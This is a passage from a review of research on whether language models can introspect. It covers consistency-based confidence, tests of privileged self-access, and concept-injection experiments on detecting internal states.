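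Consistency is still useful because a competent model gets high accuracy by consistently choosing the right option. The better it is at a subject, the more often its consistent answers will be correct. Yax and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so agreement with its own beliefs is the best general estimate of the truth available. They cite a study of human vision in which people's confidence also followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

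They also suggest, informally, that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible for any finite system, because a complete description of its limits would take up memory and have to describe itself. Guo and Li bound the memory needed for a more modest record, one that only recognises stored facts. Neither argument explains why ten models preferred consistency in these experiments, where the data contained repeated errors that training could have taught them to recognise. The simplest explanation is that consistency works on every topic, while the signs of a repeated error may differ between topics.

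### What would show privileged access

A model may report its confidence accurately without using information that only it can access. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general ability, and recent models tended to underestimate themselves. Their estimates barely changed after they used the web and ran tests on themselves. Variengien suggests that these self-descriptions come more from text about earlier models than from a model's own behaviour. The experiments were quick and concerned general ability, not particular facts.

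An outsider can also predict which questions a model will get wrong. Questions about obscure people are hard for every model, and Wikipedia page views alone predicted some kinds of error nearly as well as probes did. To show that it has privileged access to its own knowledge, a model should judge what it knows better than an outside predictor that has the same questions, the popularity of their subjects and a record of the model's earlier right and wrong answers. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could work out their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did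 not meet this one.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of such a comparison on trivia questions. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They trained each model to predict which questions A could answer and, separately, which questions B could answer.

| Model trained as predictor | Predicting what A knows (AUROC) | Predicting what B knows (AUROC) |
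|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B had a small advantage in predicting itself and model A had none, so nearly everything these predictors learned about one model's knowledge was also available to the other. However, the test left little room for a larger gap, because the models' training texts overlapped and they got many of the same questions right. Each model gave P(IK) values about 6 percentage points higher to questions only it could answer than to questions only the other could answer, which is a faint sign of knowledge specific to the model.

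The later paper *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger advantage, but for a different kind of prediction. Models were trained to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of what the model would write next. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, whereas GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The gap remained with more training examples, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

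*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. Those differences could let a model predict itself better than another model can, without any introspection. A fairer comparison would use a twin with the same training and no access to the original's internal states, but the twin would also behave almost exactly like the original.

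A second experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this. They took GPT-4o, already trained to predict its own behaviour, and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no self-prediction examples. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed description of itself memorised during the earlier training, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

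Binder and colleagues think the model may simulate its answer internally and then work out the requested property. This would also explain why it failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the main character of a story it would write. But simulating an answer doesn't reveal whether it is true. A model that always answers "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace could predict perfectly that the second letter of its answer will be "h" and still have no sign that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues also distinguish the properties in their tests, which follow from the answer alone, from correctness, which also depends on the world.

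The advantage also disappeared on the more practical task of predicting whether a model would be swayed by a hint or by a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

For knowledge of facts, Binder and colleagues propose testing whether a model trained to predict its success on some questions can do so on very different ones, and whether it predicts its own knowledge better than another model does. Yax and colleagues ran a version of the first test, and what carried over to the new questions was mostly the ability to estimate how consistently the model would answer. They did not run the second, so we do not know whether another model could have learned to predict this consistency from the questions alone. An outsider can measure consistency by asking a model the same question many times. A model that estimates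 its own consistency in a single pass uses less computation, so it might satisfy Song and colleagues' condition for privileged access. Even then, it would have privileged access only to how consistent its answer is, not to whether the fact is stored.

### Noticing an injected concept

In the experiments above, nobody knew in advance what internal state a truthful report should describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by creating the state, using the same kind of intervention as steering. For example, Lindsey records a model's hidden states on text in capital letters and subtracts its hidden states on a control prompt to get a direction for capitalized text. Lindsey then adds this direction to the model's hidden states while asking the model whether it notices an injected "thought".

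Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence must be internal. A model that notices it keeps writing about the sea, and concludes that someone has injected the sea, is only reading its own output.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in that state, and not merely blurt out the concept.

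The yes-or-no question is meant to help show whether the model meets the last requirement. If a direction pushes a model towards the word "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything unusual. Answering "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected thought seems to require a further step. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation that the requirement calls for.

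Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. They almost never reported a concept when none had been injected. In the capital letters example, the model reported an injected thought before its own output could have revealed the concept. It also described the thought as overly intense, which Lindsey warns may be an embellishment. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

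In another experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, the researcher inserts an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asks whether the model meant it. The model normally answers that the word was an accident. If the researcher also injects the concept of bread into the hidden states from before the reply, the model answers that the word was intentional. Its answers about what it intended therefore depend partly on its earlier internal states.

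A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its text that anyone had injected a concept, while its hidden states contained a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers. The model could partly report this signal when given accurate information about how introspection might work in AI. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the 3.17 needed for perfect identification. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also concludes that models do not fully show this ability by default, and cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as high as 95.5% without false alarms.

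An injection disturbs the whole computation, which could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by checking whether the same shift appears on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input. The models may therefore detect that something is odd but not where. In a separate type of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. To support a claim of privileged access, models would have to outperform such classifiers.

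After a year of such experiments, Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several of them on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, regardless of what the injection does. The companies that own the most promising models do not let outsiders run inj2ection experiments on them, so Shiller says it is up to those companies' researchers to show that their models are different. Lindsey's results on Claude remain the best evidence for some introspection, but their significance depends on ruling out the explanations that seem to work for open models.

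Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a pattern that a researcher has made unusually strong in its hidden states, not whether it can tell which facts it has stored. If the weights don't store a person's birthplace, the model may fill in "Portland" without anything unusual appearing in its hidden states. A model could therefore detect every injected concept and still be unable to tell that it had invented the city, or fail every injection test and still give well-calibrated confidence in its answers.

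A more relevant experiment would change an internal signal of the model's knowledge and check whether its stated confidence changes too. Ferrando and colleagues came close to this when they steered Gemma 2 2B, and their results give some evidence that a report of familiarity can depend on an internal signal. Running the same test for a single fact would require a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes between two questions about the same familiar person, when the weights store the answer to only one of them.
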